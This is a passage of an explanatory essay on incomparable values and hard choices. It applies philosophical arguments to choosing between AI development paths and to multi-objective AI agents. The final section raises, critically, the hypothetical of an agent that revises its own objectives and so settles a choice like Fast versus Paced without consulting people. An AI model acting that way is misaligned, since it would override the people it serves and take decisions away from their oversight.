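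John Broome replies that choosing one option over another also means choosing it over any worse version of the other. Someone who chooses law over music has also chosen law over a slightly worse career in music, so she should turn down that worse career if somebody offers it later. She may change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier choice. Broome finds it puzzling to endorse both choices at the same time. He accepts that changing her mind may leave her worse off than she could have been, but he doesn't think this makes her irrational.

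Ruth Chang argues that when no option is best, a person may commit to one, such as a life with a particular partner. The commitment creates a new reason to prefer that option. This reason remains when the same choice comes up again, so the person doesn't switch to another option.

Neither reply fully protects a country. A newly elected government can sincerely disown what the last one did, which meets Broome's condition, and the public still ends up with the weaker version of Paced. Chang's commitments belong to the people who make them, and a new government may never have shared the old one's. Bales and colleagues mention that people could also avoid such losses by taking their past decisions into account. For example, a parliament could refuse any option that is worse than one the country has already given up. It could still switch once from Paced to the weaker version of Fast, but not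 then to the weaker version of Paced.

### Gambles between futures that are on a par

In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare identifies a further difficulty, which arises when people don't know what their choice will lead to. He starts with someone who has no preference between two things and would still have none if one of them became slightly better.

Suppose a government can keep an old law on AI or pass a new one. The path of AI development will depend on the law and on a foreign election, which two parties are equally likely to win. Fast+ and Paced+ are Fast and Paced, each with one extra point of welfare.

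| | First party wins | Second party wins |
|---|---|---|
| Old law | Fast | Paced |
| New law | Paced+ | Fast+ |

The obvious case for the new law is that it adds a point of welfare to both the fast path and the paced one while leaving the chance of each at 50%. But for someone who finds the two paths on a par, the new law doesn't lead to a better result, whoever wins the election. If the first party wins, the government gets Paced+ instead of Fast, and if the second wins, it gets Fast+ instead of Paced.

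Hare thinks people should "take the sugar", which here means passing the new law. An evaluator who applies the intersection approach to average scores reaches the same verdict, because under every admissible weighting the new law's average is higher by the weight on welfare, which is between 0.2 and 0.4. Hare's own theory, prospectism, is similarly based on the ways someone could coherently fill the gaps in her preferences.

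Bales and colleagues reject prospectism. They think an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative. The old law meets this condition, so the government may keep it. One argument for their view is that someone who knew the election result would not prefer the new law. The government can be certain of this in advance, and it seems odd to require a preference that it would lose as soon as it learned the result.

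In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply that people often shouldn't share the attitudes of their better-informed selves. Suppose one ticket wins a prize if a coin lands heads and another wins the same prize if it lands tails. Someone who knew how the coin would land would prefer the winning ticket, but before the toss everyone should be indifferent between the two.

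They also look at the considerations that make the options hard to compare. In their example, a coin toss decides whether someone becomes a poet, which would be more fulfilling, or a lawyer, which would pay better. She can choose another version of the toss that swaps which side leads to which career and adds a dollar to each salary. Fulfilment is equally likely under both versions, so only money favours one of them, the version with the extra dollar. The same reasoning supports the new law, which is even with the old one on autonomy, safety and spread of power, and better on welfare.

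Francis and Gustafsson's main argument shows that it shouldn't matter which event leads to which path. They add a third possibility, Ruin, which is worse than both Fast and Paced on every dimension. If one result is better than another on every dimension, comparing them is easy, and Francis and Gustafsson think nobody should care which of two equally likely events leads to which result. Suppose there are three equally likely events.

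| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Fast | Paced | Ruin |
| Gamble 2 | Ruin | Paced | Fast |
| Gamble 3 | Paced | Ruin | Fast |
| Gamble 4 | Paced | Fast | Ruin |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping Ruin with Fast or with Paced, so a person should be indifferent between neighbouring gambles, and therefore between the first and the last. The first and last gambles both lead to Ruin in the third event, so that event can't affect the comparison. They otherwise differ only by a swap of Fast and Paced between two equally likely events, so she should be indifferent to that swap too. If so, swapping the two paths in the old law makes it neither better nor worse, and the new law improves on the swapped version whoever wins.

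A critic can object that this assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the assumption covers only results that are easy to compare, and that anyone who rejects it for those results would have to give up nearly all reasoning from probabilities.

Other philosophers use risky choices to argue that there are no gaps in value. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, assume that one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's. They also assume that a gamble is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With a few modest additional assumptions, these two principles rule out many kinds of incompleteness. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents another impossibility result, that no decision theory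 for people whose values have such gaps can satisfy a handful of plausible conditions.

Francis and Gustafsson reject the first of Tarsney and colleagues' principles with a job-offer example. One package pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The alternative is a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone might sensibly prefer the first package to the gamble, even if she can't rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

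The case for the new law seems stronger, especially in politics. Almost any AI policy changes which events lead to which future. If a government could ignore a policy's benefits whenever the policy did this, it could ignore nearly every benefit, including a cure that would arrive sooner on either path.

### Choices that bind others and can't be undone

Someone who finds two holidays on a par can pick either, and she alone lives with the result. A government that picks Fast or Paced imposes it on people who would have chosen differently. If both are permissible, officials can also favour whichever suits their friends, and nobody can show that they chose wrongly. This is a good reason to settle the choice by a vote or another procedure that the losers can accept. A vote would give people a reason to go along with the winning option, even though it wouldn't show that the option was better.

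Irreversible steps limit repeated switching but make the first choice more important, so it can be wise to start with the option that is easier to leave. Suppose Fast's 7% risk is an average because researchers think the true risk is equally likely to be almost zero or 14%. A government could begin with Paced while researchers find out which is right, then switch to Fast if it proves safe. If the delay lowers Fast's welfare score by 10 points and adds no risk, the plan's average scores are 60 for welfare, 65 for autonomy, 85 for safety and 65 for spread of power.

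| Dimension with a weight of 0.4 | Fast now | Paced for good | Paced first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 66 | 58 | **67** |
| Autonomy | 60 | 64 | **68** |
| Safety from catastrophe | 54 | 64 | **72** |
| Spread of power | 60 | 64 | **68** |

The plan beats both alternatives under every admissible weighting, even though Fast and Paced remain unranked against each other. Its advantage comes entirely from the research, so if the researchers learn nothing, the country just has Paced. If the delay takes more than 15 points off Fast's welfare score, the plan loses to Fast under the weighting that most favours welfare. The plan also requires that the government can leave Paced, and the agencies that enforce the slower pace may not want to give up their powers. Starting with Fast and slowing down later is a worse way to keep options open, because by then a catastrophe may have happened,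 or one company may be too far ahead to agree to slow down.

When waiting won't help, a government can look for a policy that does tolerably well under every weighting. It can choose the option whose lowest total across the weightings is highest, or the one with the smallest maximum regret, which is the largest gap between an option's total and the best option's total under the same weights.

| | Lowest total | Maximum regret |
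|---|---|---|
| Fast, each weight at least 0.20 | 54 | 10 |
| Single, each weight at least 0.20 | 42 | 22 |
| Paced, each weight at least 0.20 | **58** | **8** |
| Fast, each weight at least 0.15 | 48 | **17.5** |
| Single, each weight at least 0.15 | 34 | 31.5 |
| Paced, each weight at least 0.15 | **53.5** | 18.5 |

Paced is the cautious choice by both methods if every weight must be at least 0.20. If weights as low as 0.15 are allowed, Fast has the smaller maximum regret, because Paced scores far below the best option when welfare has a weight of 0.55. Both methods use only the extreme weightings, so one person with unusual views can change the verdict by getting a wider range accepted. They are still useful for finding options that hardly anyone would consider a disaster, which excludes Single.

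### AI agents with several objectives

AI agents also choose between options while pursuing several objectives. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) examines whether they can recognise a choice in which neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. The paper is a philosophical argument about how engineers design agents and reports no experiment, but it is more technical than Chang's earlier criticism of AI design.

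Wang considers two designs. In the first, the agent adds up weighted objectives. A self-driving car's planning software may combine safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use into one score and pick the path that scores best. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible view of how to share risk. In the second design, the software lists every option that no other option dominates. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of simulated policies for distributing donated livers. They plotted the trade-offs between outcomes such as deaths, regional fairness and transport distance, and left the final choice to policymakers.

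Wang concludes that neither design can identify a hard choice. A weighted sum can only produce a winner or a tie, as Chang had also argued. A list of undominated options can include easy choices as well as hard ones. For instance, if preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake serve different objectives, neither dominates the other.

Wang thinks this causes three problems. First, there may be no exactly correct weights for an agent to learn, even if every ethicist agrees about values. Second, people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust a person who found it easy to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Third, records of people's choices can mislead an agent. Someone who went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon, picked it at random, or come to prefer it while thinking about the trip.

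Wang's suggested remedy closely resembles Sen's intersection approach. An agent would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher. With the four weightings used above, the agent would rank Paced above Single and report that it could not rank Fast and Paced. An extra point of welfare for Fast wouldn't change that report, so the agent would pass the small improvement test. Wang has not tested whether this would work in practice.

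The models could also disagree because the designers were unsure of the right weights. Wang rejects other signs of a hard choice, such as an agent spreading its probabilities evenly over several actions, because they don't distinguish hard choices from uncertainty. The same objection seems to apply to disagreement among the models. Wang answers that the models should represent weightings that are all permissible, with no single correct one. But whether they do depends on why the designers chose them, and nobody could tell that from the agent's behaviour.

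Wang excludes large language models (LLMs), arguing that they predict text and play the role of a decision maker instead of weighing real options. That distinction matters less to people affected by what an LLM-based agent does on their behalf.

An agent that did recognise a hard choice could ask a person, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it had a preference. Asking a person is often too slow, as in driving. Picking at random is quick but seems wrong for grave decisions. Wang thinks no current technology lets an agent revise its objectives as freely as people revise theirs. Wang also thinks that letting an agent do so could be dangerous, because it might end up with aims its users don't share. In a choice like the one between Fast and Paced, there is time to ask people, and an agent that settled it by revising its own objectives would have decided everyone's future without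 consulting them.
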